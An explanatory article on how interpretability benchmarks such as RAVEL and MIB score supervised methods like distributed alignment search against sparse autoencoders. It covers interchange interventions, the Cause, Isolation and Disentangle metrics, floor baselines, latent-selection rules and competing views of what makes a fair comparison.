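# How evaluation protocols decide comparisons between supervised methods and sparse dictionaries

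## What is being compared and how it is scored

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "Paris is in the continent of", a competent model predicts "Europe". To do this, the network has to use the fact that Paris is in Europe, and one branch of interpretability research tries to find the numbers inside the network that encode such facts.

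A supervised method uses labelled examples of the fact to search for the part of the network's internal state that controls it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or sparse dictionary, is trained without labels. This produces a large set of general-purpose features, and a researcher must then pick out the ones that correspond to the fact.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset and scores that most benchmark comparisons of supervised methods and sparse dictionaries use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of *RAVEL* in a wider benchmark with several tasks and models. Supervised methods lead on both, but the size of their lead depends on how evaluators set up the comparison. To see why, we need to know what each method does to the model and what the score measures.

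### Activations, features and swaps

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for every token it processes. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one token after one layer is an *activation vector*. In Llama2-7B, which Huang and colleagues studied, each activation vector has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. Researchers in this area usually call a single entry a neuron.

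A typical neuron helps represent many concepts, and a typical concept is spread over many neurons, so researchers change coordinates. A *featurizer* is any map from an activation vector to a new set of coordinates, and a feature set is a choice of some of those coordinates. Leaving the neurons as they are is a trivial featurizer. Principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the vector so that the first coordinates capture the most variance, is another featurizer. In the framework of Mueller and colleagues, the map should be invertible, so that researchers can edit the new coordinates and then convert them back to an activation vector the model can use.

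To test whether the chosen coordinates carry a concept, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. They run the model on a source input, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the chosen features at the token "Tokyo". They then run the model on a base input, "Paris is in the continent of", overwrite those features at the token "Paris" with the recorded values, map the result back to an activation vector and let the model finish. If the model now answers "Asia", the features carried the continent in a way that affects the model's output. A *counterfactual pair* consists of a base input, a source input and the answer expected if only the target variable were taken from the source input.

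One advantage of this procedure over adding noise or setting features to a constant is that each swapped feature takes a value the model produces on some input. But the combination of Tokyo's continent with everything else about Paris may be one that no sentence would produce.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model, on activation vectors collected while the model reads a large body of text. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give for their evaluation suite, it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

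$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation value of one *latent*. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_d$. The decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the activation values, to produce $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

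There are usually several times more latents than neurons. The SAEs of Huang and colleagues unpack 4,096 neurons into 16,384 latents. With so many directions available the rebuilding task would be easy, and the result meaningless, without a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the latents' activation values, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$, so training drives a latent to zero unless it lowers the error by more than it adds to this term. The average number of latents active on a token is the dictionary's L0. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents, which fixes L0 in advance.

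In practice, nearly all of a sparse dictionary's latents are inactive. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, and found 95 to 98 per cent of the latents inactive.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't include concepts such as cities or continents. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations sparsely will also be ones a person can name, but this has to be tested. An SAE's output only approximates its input, so intervening through an SAE slightly disturbs the model even before anyone swaps a latent. A rotation loses no information, so it doesn't introduce this error.

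### How DAS learns a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead starts with counterfactual pairs for one named variable. It then looks for directions in the model's activations along which swapping values between the paired inputs produces the expected answers.

Formally, DAS learns a rotation of the activation vector and reserves the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated space for the variable. Since only those $k$ directions matter, Huang and colleagues learn them alone, as the rows of a matrix $W$ with orthogonal rows of unit length. The swap then reads

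$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\, h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\, h_{\text{source}} .$$

The first term removes from the base activation whatever lies in the learned subspace, and the second puts the source's share there instead.

A toy case with two neurons shows the advantage of intervening on a direction rather than on individual neurons. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and the model stores the variable in the sum of the two neurons and something else in their difference. Copying the first neuron from source to base gives (1, 1), and copying the second gives (3, 5). Either copy changes both the sum and the difference. DAS with the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (4, 2), whose sum is 6, as in the source, and whose difference is 2, as in the base.

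Training finds that direction by ordinary gradient descent, starting from random directions. For each counterfactual pair, the training code performs the swap, runs the rest of the language model and uses cross-entropy to measure how far the output is from the expected answer. It then adjusts $W$ but not the language model's own weights.

Plain DAS trains only on cases where the answer should change, so it has no reason to avoid directions that drag other facts along. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training case. In *multi-task DAS* (MDAS), the code also applies the swap to prompts about the other attributes, and there the expected answer is the one the model would have given anyway. With $A$ for the target attribute and $\mathcal{A}$ for the full set, the loss is

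$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(A^*) .$$

### How a learned mask picks features

DAS builds directions to order. With an SAE the directions already exist, and somebody has to say which latents stand for "continent". One way is to learn that too. A *learned mask* (the papers call it differential binary masking or desiderata-based masking, both DBM) assigns one adjustable number $m_i$ to each feature and mixes base and source accordingly:

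$$f_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1 - \sigma(m/T)\bigr) \odot f_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot f_{\text{source}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A feature comes from the source when its $\sigma$ value is near 1 and stays with the base when it is near 0. $T$ is a temperature that falls during training.

An on/off choice has no gradient to train on, so the temperature makes the choice gradual. At $T = 10$, a feature with $m_i = 0.5$ has a mixing weight of $\sigma(0.05)$, about 0.51. This is nearly an even blend, and small changes in $m_i$ shift the output smoothly. At $T = 0.1$ the weight is $\sigma(5)$, about 0.993, which is almost a full swap. For a feature with $m_i = -0.5$, the weight falls from 0.49 to 0.007. Chaudhary and Geiger lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1, and Karvonen and colleagues lower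 it from 1 to 0.0001. As in DAS, the training signal is the gap between the model's answer after the swap and the expected answer. A multi-task version adds the "keep" cases, and some versions add a penalty on large masks.

The same code can train a mask over SAE latents, neurons or principal components, which makes it useful for comparing featurizers with everything else held constant. Masking SAE latents is only partly unsupervised, because the dictionary is learned without labels but the mask is trained on counterfactual pairs, as DAS is.

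### The RAVEL dataset

RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models. Its creators wanted entities that each have several attributes, some closely related and some hardly at all, so that a method has to find one attribute without taking hold of its neighbours. There are five entity types:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
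| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

The attributes are deliberately related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is enough for a good guess at the country, but not for certainty. Latitude and longitude barely predict each other, though the answers to both are the same kind of number.

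There are two kinds of prompts. An *attribute prompt* mentions the entity and leaves one attribute for the model to fill in, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts are plain sentences and others are fragments of structured data with a blank field. Some also begin with solved examples. *Entity prompts*, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, mention the entity without leaving an attribute to fill in. The base input is always an attribute prompt, because the model has to give an answer, but the source input can be either kind. When the source is an entity prompt, the features have to capture Tokyo's continent from a sentence that doesn't mention continents.

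Before scoring, the evaluators keep only facts that the model reliably gets right. If a model already places Paris in Africa, they can't tell what a swap did to its knowledge of Europe. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates with the highest accuracy. That left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, on which the unmodified model is 94 to 97 per cent accurate, depending on the entity type. The filter removes much more when the model is weak. Chaudhary and Geiger gave GPT-2 small five solved examples in every prompt, dropped every city whose name takes more than one token, and were left with 40 cities.

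Huang and colleagues also hold out data in two ways. The "Entity" setting tests whether features found on Paris also work on a city left out of training. It uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The "Context" setting tests whether the features still work when the wording is new, so it splits the templates in those proportions and keeps the entities the same.

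### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Write $A$ for the target attribute, $F_A$ for the features a method has picked for it, $E$ for the base entity and $E'$ for the source entity. Let $\mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x')$ be the model's answer on base prompt $x$ after it receives the values of $F_A$ from source prompt $x'$. The *Cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should:

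$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, \mathrm{II}(F_A, x, x') = A_{E'} \,\bigr],$$

where $x$ asks for attribute $A$ and $A_{E'}$ is the source entity's value. The *Isolation* score applies the same swap to prompts $x^*$ that ask for some other attribute $A^*$, and counts how often the answer stays put:

$$\mathrm{Isolation}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, \mathrm{II}(F_A, x^*, x') = A^*_{E} \,\bigr].$$

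*Disentangle* is the plain average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Isolation}(A)\bigr].$$

Huang and colleagues average this score over the attributes of each entity type, then over the five types, to get a method's headline figure. Mueller and colleagues report a single accuracy on their RAVEL task, which is much the same average because half of their base prompts ask about the target attribute and half about something else.

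In a hypothetical example, the target attribute is *country*, the base city is Paris, the source city is Tokyo, and the only other attributes are continent and language. After the swap, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its continent as Europe and its language as French.

| Base prompts ask for | Answer that counts as a success | Prompts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
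| Country | Japan | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| Continent | Europe | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Language | French | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Cause is 0.70. Isolation averages over attributes, not prompts, so it is the mean of 0.60 and 0.90, or 0.75. Disentangle is (0.70 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.725, which papers usually print as 72.5. Pooling the 70 prompts would have raised Isolation to 57/70, or 0.81, because the language prompts scored higher and outnumber the continent prompts.

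The Cause score counts all twelve failures on country the same way, though they could differ in kind. For example, the model might have output "France" seven times because the swap changed too little, and "China" five times because the swap changed something but garbled it.

The example also shows that the demand is odd, since no city is in both Japan and Europe. If a model worked out the continent from the country, it would fail the continent prompts however well the method had located the country. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may store two attributes so that no features separate them, and that a perfect score is not guaranteed to be possible. The highest achievable score is unknown and may differ between attributes.

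### Two ways to score fifty

A method that picks no features still scores 0.50 on Disentangle. The swap changes nothing, so with the counts above, the model outputs "France" on all 40 country prompts, "Europe" on all 20 continent prompts and "French" on all 50 language prompts. Cause is therefore 0 and Isolation is 1.

If the method picks every feature, the whole vector for Tokyo replaces the whole vector for Paris. If the transfer is complete, the model outputs "Japan", "Asia" and "Japanese", so Cause is 1, Isolation is 0, and Disentangle is again 0.50. A method that loses as much Isolation as it gains in Cause will stay at 0.50 between the two extremes without separating any attributes.

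The full swap tends to score lower than this on real data, because one vector at one token does not hold all of the model's information about an entity. Huang and colleagues measured it at 40.5 on unseen entities and 39.5 on unseen templates. In Mueller and colleagues' RAVEL task, it averages between 45 and 53 across layers, depending on the model and attribute, although the best single layer reaches 62 for the continent attribute.

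That 62 suggests a problem with the arithmetic, because both derivations assume that the two cities differ on every attribute. If Berlin takes Tokyo's place in the pair, the right answer for the continent is "Europe" whether or not the swap worked. If a share $s$ of the pairs agree on the target attribute, doing nothing scores $(1+s)/2$. If the pairs agree on the other attributes at an average rate $r$, a complete swap scores $(1+r)/2$. For verb definitions, where every value is unique, $s$ is zero. But there are only six continents, and only two textures for physical objects, so the score for doing nothing rises unless the evaluators screen out matching pairs.

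The score for doing nothing can be high. Chaudhary and Geiger built 1,600 pairs for each target from their 40 cities, the number you get by pairing every city with every city, itself included. They trained a mask over plain neurons in layer 1 to change the continent and keep the country. It swapped 12 per cent of the neurons and scored 72, with the country kept in 97 per cent of cases and the continent matching the source in 48 per cent. A mask trained to change the country and keep the continent swapped 89 per cent of the neurons and scored 71, with the country changed in 96 per cent of cases and the continent kept in 46 per cent. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, these results are about what you would get from swapping nothing and swapping everything, respectively. Chaudhary and Geiger do not draw that inference, but they plot the score of an "empty intervention" beside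 each method, which is the right baseline.

So a score near the floor says very little until one splits it. The verb results of Huang and colleagues on unseen entities show how different the halves can be:

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 78.6 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| DAS | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| MDAS | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 |

The features from PCA come close to a full swap, while those from MDAS, the best method on the benchmark overall, have almost no effect on verbs they were not trained on. DAS features fall halfway between the two, and DAS scores within about two points of MDAS.

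The average can also vary less than its components. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the RAVEL evaluation five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. Disentangle, the average of Cause and Isolation, had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001, while Cause had a mean of 0.676 and a standard deviation of 0.019. Isolation must therefore have moved by nearly as much as Cause in the opposite direction. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by 0.075 on Cause for the difference to be meaningful, compared with 0.004 on Disentangle. A small gap on Cause alone is therefore weak evidence, and the usual remedy is to repeat the run and report every score. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) does this, giving Cause, Isolation and the overall score, each with its spread over five training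 seeds.

All of these formulas take the features $F_A$ as given, and studies disagree mostly about how a method finds them. Evaluators have to choose a *selection rule*, which picks the latents that represent the attribute, and decide how many latents it may combine. They also decide how much labelled data and training each method receives. They choose the *intervention site*, meaning the layer, token and component where the swap happens, and what to do there with the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Finally, they choose which dictionary represents SAEs as a class and which of RAVEL's attributes it has to separate.

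## Four views of a fair comparison

Researchers disagree about these settings partly because they want to learn different things from the score. Suppose an evaluator trains a mask over an SAE's latents to find "continent", and the result is poor. The dictionary may have no set of latents that controls the continent, or it may have a good set that the training failed to find. Someone studying what SAEs learn needs to tell these cases apart, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who has to edit a model right away.

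### Present in a dictionary, or findable by a user

Write $Q(S)$ for the Disentangle score that a set of latents $S$ would get on an unlimited supply of fresh prompts. Whether a variable is present in a dictionary depends on the best set there is. What a user gets depends on the set $\hat{S}(D)$ that some selection rule returns from the user's labelled data $D$. The two are related by

$$Q\bigl(\hat{S}(D)\bigr) \le \max_{S} Q(S),$$

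and the shortfall is what the search loses.

Nobody can compute the maximum directly. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, the size Huang and colleagues used, contains about 134 million pairs, and each pair would need its own run over the test prompts. Testing every larger set is infeasible. Evaluators therefore estimate presence by running a good search. If the set it finds scores well on fresh data, a good set exists, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed it.

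Here are some invented results for one dictionary, with continent as the target:

| Test | Disentangle |
|---|---|
| Mask trained on 10,000 counterfactual pairs, which selects 300 latents | 0.90 |
| DAS trained on the same 10,000 pairs | 0.92 |
| Best five latents that a search could find | 0.62 |
| Mask trained on 50 pairs | 0.66 |
| DAS trained on the same 50 pairs | 0.74 |

Four readers could draw different conclusions from these results, each corresponding to a position in the literature about how to run the comparison. An evaluator would conclude from the top two rows that the dictionary contains information about the continent. A researcher who hoped to find the continent in a handful of latents would see a score of 0.62, not far above the 0.50 for doing nothing. A user with 50 labelled pairs should pick DAS. Someone who hopes the dictionary will reveal concepts nobody thought of would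 learn almost nothing from any row.

### The same selection step for every featurizer

Chaudhary and Geiger, and later Mueller and colleagues, train the same kind of mask over neurons and over SAE latents. They say they want to know whether an SAE gives better units than neurons for locating a known concept. Because the search is the same in both cases, a difference in score is more likely to come from the choice of units.

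On this view DAS is more a reference point than a competitor. Both papers call it a "skyline", meaning a level that shows how much room there is to improve on the neurons. Mueller and colleagues say its lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method in their comparison that builds its features from labels. Chaudhary and Geiger explain why the skyline is still relevant to SAEs. In GPT-2 small, DAS finds separate linear subspaces for a city's country and its continent, so an SAE whose features span those subspaces could do as well.

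A dictionary can contain exactly the right direction and still fall short of DAS, because swapping a latent's value can move the activation too far along that direction. In the toy case with two neurons, the base activation was (3, 1), the source was (1, 5), and the model stored the variable in the sum. Suppose an SAE latent has decoder direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction DAS found. If the latent's encoder also depends on the sum, swapping its value gives (4, 2), the same as DAS. But if the encoder depends only on the second neuron, the latent's value rises from 1 to 5, and the swap adds $4 \times (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ to the base. Ignoring reconstruction error, the result is roughly (5.8, 3.8). The difference between the neurons is still 2, as it should be, but their sum is about 9.7 instead of 6.

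A test for whether a variable is present should give every featurizer the same mask training, on the same pairs, at the same site. DAS should clearly beat the neurons at that site, since otherwise an SAE has no room to show an improvement, and Chaudhary and Geiger chose theirs on that basis. The conditions should also be generous. Chaudhary and Geiger drew their test pairs from the same 40 cities as their training pairs, explicitly to give the SAEs the best chance. This is a sensible way to look for signs of the variable, though it would be a poor test of a tool meant for use on new cities. The leniency also helps DAS, so it may raise the skyline along with the other scores.

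One objection is that the amount of fitting can differ even when the selection step is the same. A mask over the SAE of Huang and colleagues has four times as many adjustable numbers as a mask over the neurons, which could help the SAE or make the search harder.

Other methods can also beat the skyline. Mueller and colleagues tested how well methods locate the answer token on an easy set of school science questions, using Gemma-2 2B (a small Google model). At each method's best single layer, DAS scored 94, masked neurons 99, and swapping the whole vector 100. On their RAVEL task, DAS leads for every attribute and both models, so it is accurate to call it a ceiling for those runs, though a better-tuned method could still beat it.

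People who train SAEs to get readable latents complain instead that a mask can pass this test with a set that no one could read.

### A cap on the number of latents

Researchers train sparse dictionaries hoping that a concept will be represented by one or a few latents that a person can inspect. A mask that can combine hundreds of latents doesn't test whether this happens.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, argue for limiting the number of features an edit may change. Their task is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". An edit tries to change, for instance, which name is the right answer. They point out that such an edit is trivial if the evaluator may change many features, even when the features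 are random directions. Replacing the whole activation with the desired one is equally trivial. They therefore restrict the number of features and also measure how much of the activation the edit removes.

This argument is about cheating, not readability. Makelov and colleagues deliberately leave the features' meanings out of the editing test, since they think a few latents might give useful control even if no one can interpret them. They test interpretability separately.

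Karvonen and colleagues do tie the limit on latents to human readers. They write that the right number depends on the use, because one latent per concept is ideal for human interpretation but the model may distribute a concept over several. For their ablation tests, they concentrate on sets of 20, which they consider practical to analyse by hand. Their benchmark mainly compares SAEs with one another, though. Its design implies that readability should also govern comparisons with DAS, but they don't argue for this.

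Karvonen and colleagues also object to the swap itself. Swapping a few influential latents can change a model's answer while much of the concept remains elsewhere in the dictionary. Suppose that 100 latents carry equal shares of the information about gender. Swapping ten of them might be enough to change the model's answer, but setting the same ten to zero leaves 90 per cent of the information in place, and a classifier could still use it. They therefore built two tests around zeroing. In one, evaluators start with a classifier that should predict a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender, then zero a small set of latents to see whether that reliance disappears. In the other, they zero the latents for one class and check that the classifiers for the other classes still work. However, Karvonen and colleagues still train a mask for the RAVEL test in the same suite.

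Anyone who sets a cap also has to decide what counts towards it. RAVEL's cities lie on six continents. If a dictionary has one latent per continent, moving Paris to Asia takes two changes, switching Europe off and Asia on, but a fixed set of latents for every pair of cities would need all six. The gap grows with the number of values, and the data of Makelov and colleagues include 216 names. They let each edit choose its own latents, because requiring one set for all prompts would assume that the dictionary reserves certain latents for each attribute. RAVEL's scoring relies on that assumption, since it uses the same feature set $F_A$ for every prompt. A limit of five latents would therefore be much stricter in RAVEL than in the protocol of Makelov and colleagues. Comparing the number of latents with the number of DAS dimensions is also difficult, because a single direction can encode several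 values at different points along it.

The evidence against tight caps comes from studies that find concepts scattered. *AlignSAE* (2025) computes an effective number of features for each of six relations. If $B_{c,k}$ is the share of concept $c$ that falls on feature $k$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k B_{c,k} \log B_{c,k}\Bigr),$$

which equals 1 when one feature has everything and 500 when 500 features have equal shares. For an ordinary SAE it comes to hundreds or thousands in every layer. The ordinary SAE is the baseline for a new design with added concept labels, so its creators had no great reason to show it at its best, and the measure concerns where a concept registers, not which latents control the output. Still, numbers of that size are hard to square with a cap of 20.

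*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. Matching each human-annotated concept to a group of latents consistently worked better than matching it to a single latent. Some advantage is expected, since a procedure that may use several latents can usually still choose just one.

Supporters of a cap can accept all of this and answer that a concept split across a thousand latents is the failure they want to detect. That seems right if the aim is units that people can read, but it has no bearing on whether the variable is present. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs split a two-valued attribute into ten or more latents. They note that this need not be a failure, because the attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of what the model computes. An evaluator who wants to serve both sides can report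 the score at many set sizes and let readers choose.

### The same labels and fitting for every method

A user with 200 labelled pairs and a day of computing time could train DAS, train a mask over an SAE, or pick a few latents by hand after looking at the texts that activate them. For her, a fair comparison gives each method the same 200 pairs and the same opportunity to tune, then scores the result on fresh data. It treats DAS like any other method and gives an SAE no credit for containing a set of latents that she couldn't have found.

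This position is mostly implicit in how people design experiments. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) comes closest to stating it, in a warning about its results on Imagenette, a small image-classification dataset. A supervised linear classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.998 on the data it was fitted to. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The paper cautions that these are not "supervision-matched comparisons" and interprets the gap as a difference in how accessible the information is. It doesn't say what a matched comparison would look like.

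The study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Position*, has a design that comes close. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on SAE latents computed from those activations. They repeated the comparison with scarce labels, noisy labels and unbalanced classes. The SAE classifier did not outperform the one trained on raw activations in any of these settings.

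Peng and colleagues explain the result by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, but this isn't enough to explain it. Lost information limits what a classifier can achieve with unlimited labels. With few labels, a better set of coordinates could easily make up for a small loss. An SAE ought to have its best chance when labels are scarce, so its failure there is more informative. But these tasks test concept detection, and methods may rank differently on RAVEL's swaps.

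Methods given the same labels can still differ in how many parameters they train. DAS with four directions in Llama2-7B trains 4 × 4,096, or 16,384, parameters, the same number as a mask over the SAE of Huang and colleagues. With one direction, it trains a quarter as many. An evaluator would also have to count the layers and token positions that each method may try, and the tuning runs. Mueller and colleagues say that they didn't tune any of their methods exhaustively, so it's unclear how much each would gain from more tuning.

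Unlabelled data are hard to account for in a fair comparison. On a multiple-choice task with only about 100 examples, Mueller and colleagues found that masks over principal components did badly, and they suspect that there was too little data to compute good components. For the answer token in Gemma-2 2B, the average score across layers was 57 for principal components and 73 for SAE latents. The SAE had already been trained on a large body of text. That training could be seen as an unfair advantage or as the main reason to use an SAE, depending on who has to do it. A laboratory that wants one variable would hardly train an SAE just to find it, but a user can download a public one for free and reuse it for other variables.

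Labels may be misleading when the properties they mark are correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares SAEs with supervised linear classifiers on sentences with known properties, such as active or passive voice and past or present tense, and varies how strongly those properties are correlated. If nearly all of a user's passive sentences are in the past tense, a supervised method can learn to detect tense instead of voice. An SAE trained beforehand on varied text won't necessarily have this problem, though a mask trained on the user's sentences could reintroduce it.

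Those who care about presence reply that a matched comparison tests the dictionary, the selection rule and the size of the label budget together, so if the result is poor, nobody can tell which of them caused the failure. A user may not mind, but somebody trying to build a better SAE would.

Matching fails when there are no labelled pairs, because DAS can't start without them. A user with an SAE can still get candidates, for example by having a language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it and then reading the descriptions. She may also find something she wasn't looking for.

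### Variables that nobody named in advance

All the tests so far begin with a variable that a person chose. Makelov and colleagues call this the central conceptual limitation of their own method and compare the risk to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". Several fundamentally different descriptions of a task could fit the model's computations equally well, and a dictionary that follows one of them would look bad to an evaluator who had picked another. Mueller and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a model's concepts may not relate to those a person would use for the same task.

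Neither group concludes that evaluators should stop testing named variables. Makelov and colleagues argue that these attributes are good targets because people care about them. Someone who wants to control the model, for example, will want to change the name it is about to produce. They also require evidence that the attributes suit the model, so before scoring any SAE they build a dictionary from the labels and check that editing with it reproduces the effect of changing the prompt. They tried other sets of attributes and found none that did better.

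Peng and colleagues go further and divide the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept and the method acts on it. The well-known negative results for SAEs fall in this category. In what they call discovering unknown concepts, the researcher supplies a question and gets concepts back. One of their examples uses news headlines and data on how much engagement each received. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict engagement, and have a language model describe those latents in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives without an SAE, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another example, a team studying how a model writes a rhyming couplet found that a feature for "rabbit" was active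 before the model began the line that ends in that word. Researchers probably would not have thought to test for "rabbit" in advance.

Poor latents can still be useful for discovery because a person can check the output. Once a latent has led a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, the researcher can label headlines for protest directly and no longer needs the latent. It then matters little if the latent fired on only half of the protest headlines. In a RAVEL swap, the same unreliability directly lowers the score.

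For evaluation, this suggests giving an SAE a question instead of a variable and checking the concepts it returns. Where evaluators do test named variables, they should count a failure against a dictionary only if some other method can find the variable at the same site. For example, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable in two-digit addition that records whether to carry a one. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 31 across layers and SAE latents averaged 32, both at chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear features can't capture, and neither explanation would make the result the SAE's fault.

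That defence doesn't extend to the RAVEL attributes on which DAS succeeds. If a trained subspace can change a city's continent and preserve its country, then the two attributes can be separated in the model's activations, whatever concepts the model uses. This shows that someone can control the variable from that subspace, which is weaker than showing that the model treats it as a unit, but RAVEL only tests for control.

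*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes earlier findings that training the same SAE on the same data with a different random seed can produce very different concepts. This is another difficulty for the idea that a dictionary reveals the model's own concepts, because two dictionaries that disagree can't both be the model's own list. Makelov and colleagues found that the many latents into which their SAEs split one attribute were similar across seeds and datasets at rates above chance, but that is only weak support for a claim about what a model really represents.

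The headline example shows that an SAE can find useful concepts in a collection of texts, which is different from finding the variables that a language model computes with. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they won't persuade some researchers, who think the most important problems involve acting on known concepts, but they don't rule out that SAEs could become competitive on those problems. Their argument gives a good reason not to dismiss SAEs over a RAVEL score, but no reason to think the score is an inaccurate measure of what RAVEL tests.

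### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of this disagreement is about purposes, and no experiment will settle it. The rest turns on matters of fact:

- How often does a trained mask miss a good set of latents? An evaluator could add the directions that DAS learned to an SAE as extra latents, two per direction because a latent's value can't be negative. A good set would then certainly exist, and the evaluator could see how many labelled pairs the mask needs to find it.
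- How quickly does the score rise with the number of latents, and does it rise more slowly for a dictionary of random directions? If the random dictionary catches up at a few hundred latents, then high scores at that size come from the mask.
- Does DAS keep its lead when every method gets the same few dozen pairs and the same tuning?
- Do SAEs trained from different seeds fail on the same variables? Failures that move around with the seed are more likely to be accidents of training than signs that the model uses other concepts.
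- Do the SAEs that do best on RAVEL also produce the best hypotheses about data that nobody has labelled? If they do, tests on named variables are a usable proxy for discovery, and the fish can climb after all.

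## Choosing the latents: a classifier or a learned mask

The main benchmark studies pick an SAE's latents in one of two ways. Some train a classifier to predict the target attribute from the latents and keep the latents it relies on. Others train a mask on the outcomes of swaps. DAS has no selection step, so a poor selection rule lowers only the SAE's score and widens the gap between the two methods for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

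### The classifier in the original RAVEL comparison

Huang and colleagues chose SAE latents with a classifier, a linear model trained to predict an attribute's value from the latents. An L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights, drove most of them to zero. The latents whose weights stayed above a small threshold became the feature set. They chose principal components in the same way. They trained neuron masks and DAS on counterfactual pairs instead, so a feature counted only if swapping it produced the expected answer.

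These are the Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types:

| Method | How it used labels | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector swap | Not at all | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Classifier picks components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Classifier picks latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute values shape a subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | Swap outcomes train a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
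| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, plus "keep" cases | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Swap outcomes train a subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | The same, plus "keep" cases | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues list the SAE as having no supervision. The dictionary was trained without labels, but the classifier that chose the latents they scored was trained on attribute labels. They also tuned each method's settings, including the strength of the classifier's penalty, by the Disentangle score on held-out development data, so swap outcomes had a small part in choosing the SAE's latents too.

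The SAE's score of 48.6 is slightly below the 50 that a method gets for swapping nothing. A selection rule that chose no latents could have done about as well, apart from any damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Either the dictionary had few useful latents or the classifier chose the wrong ones.

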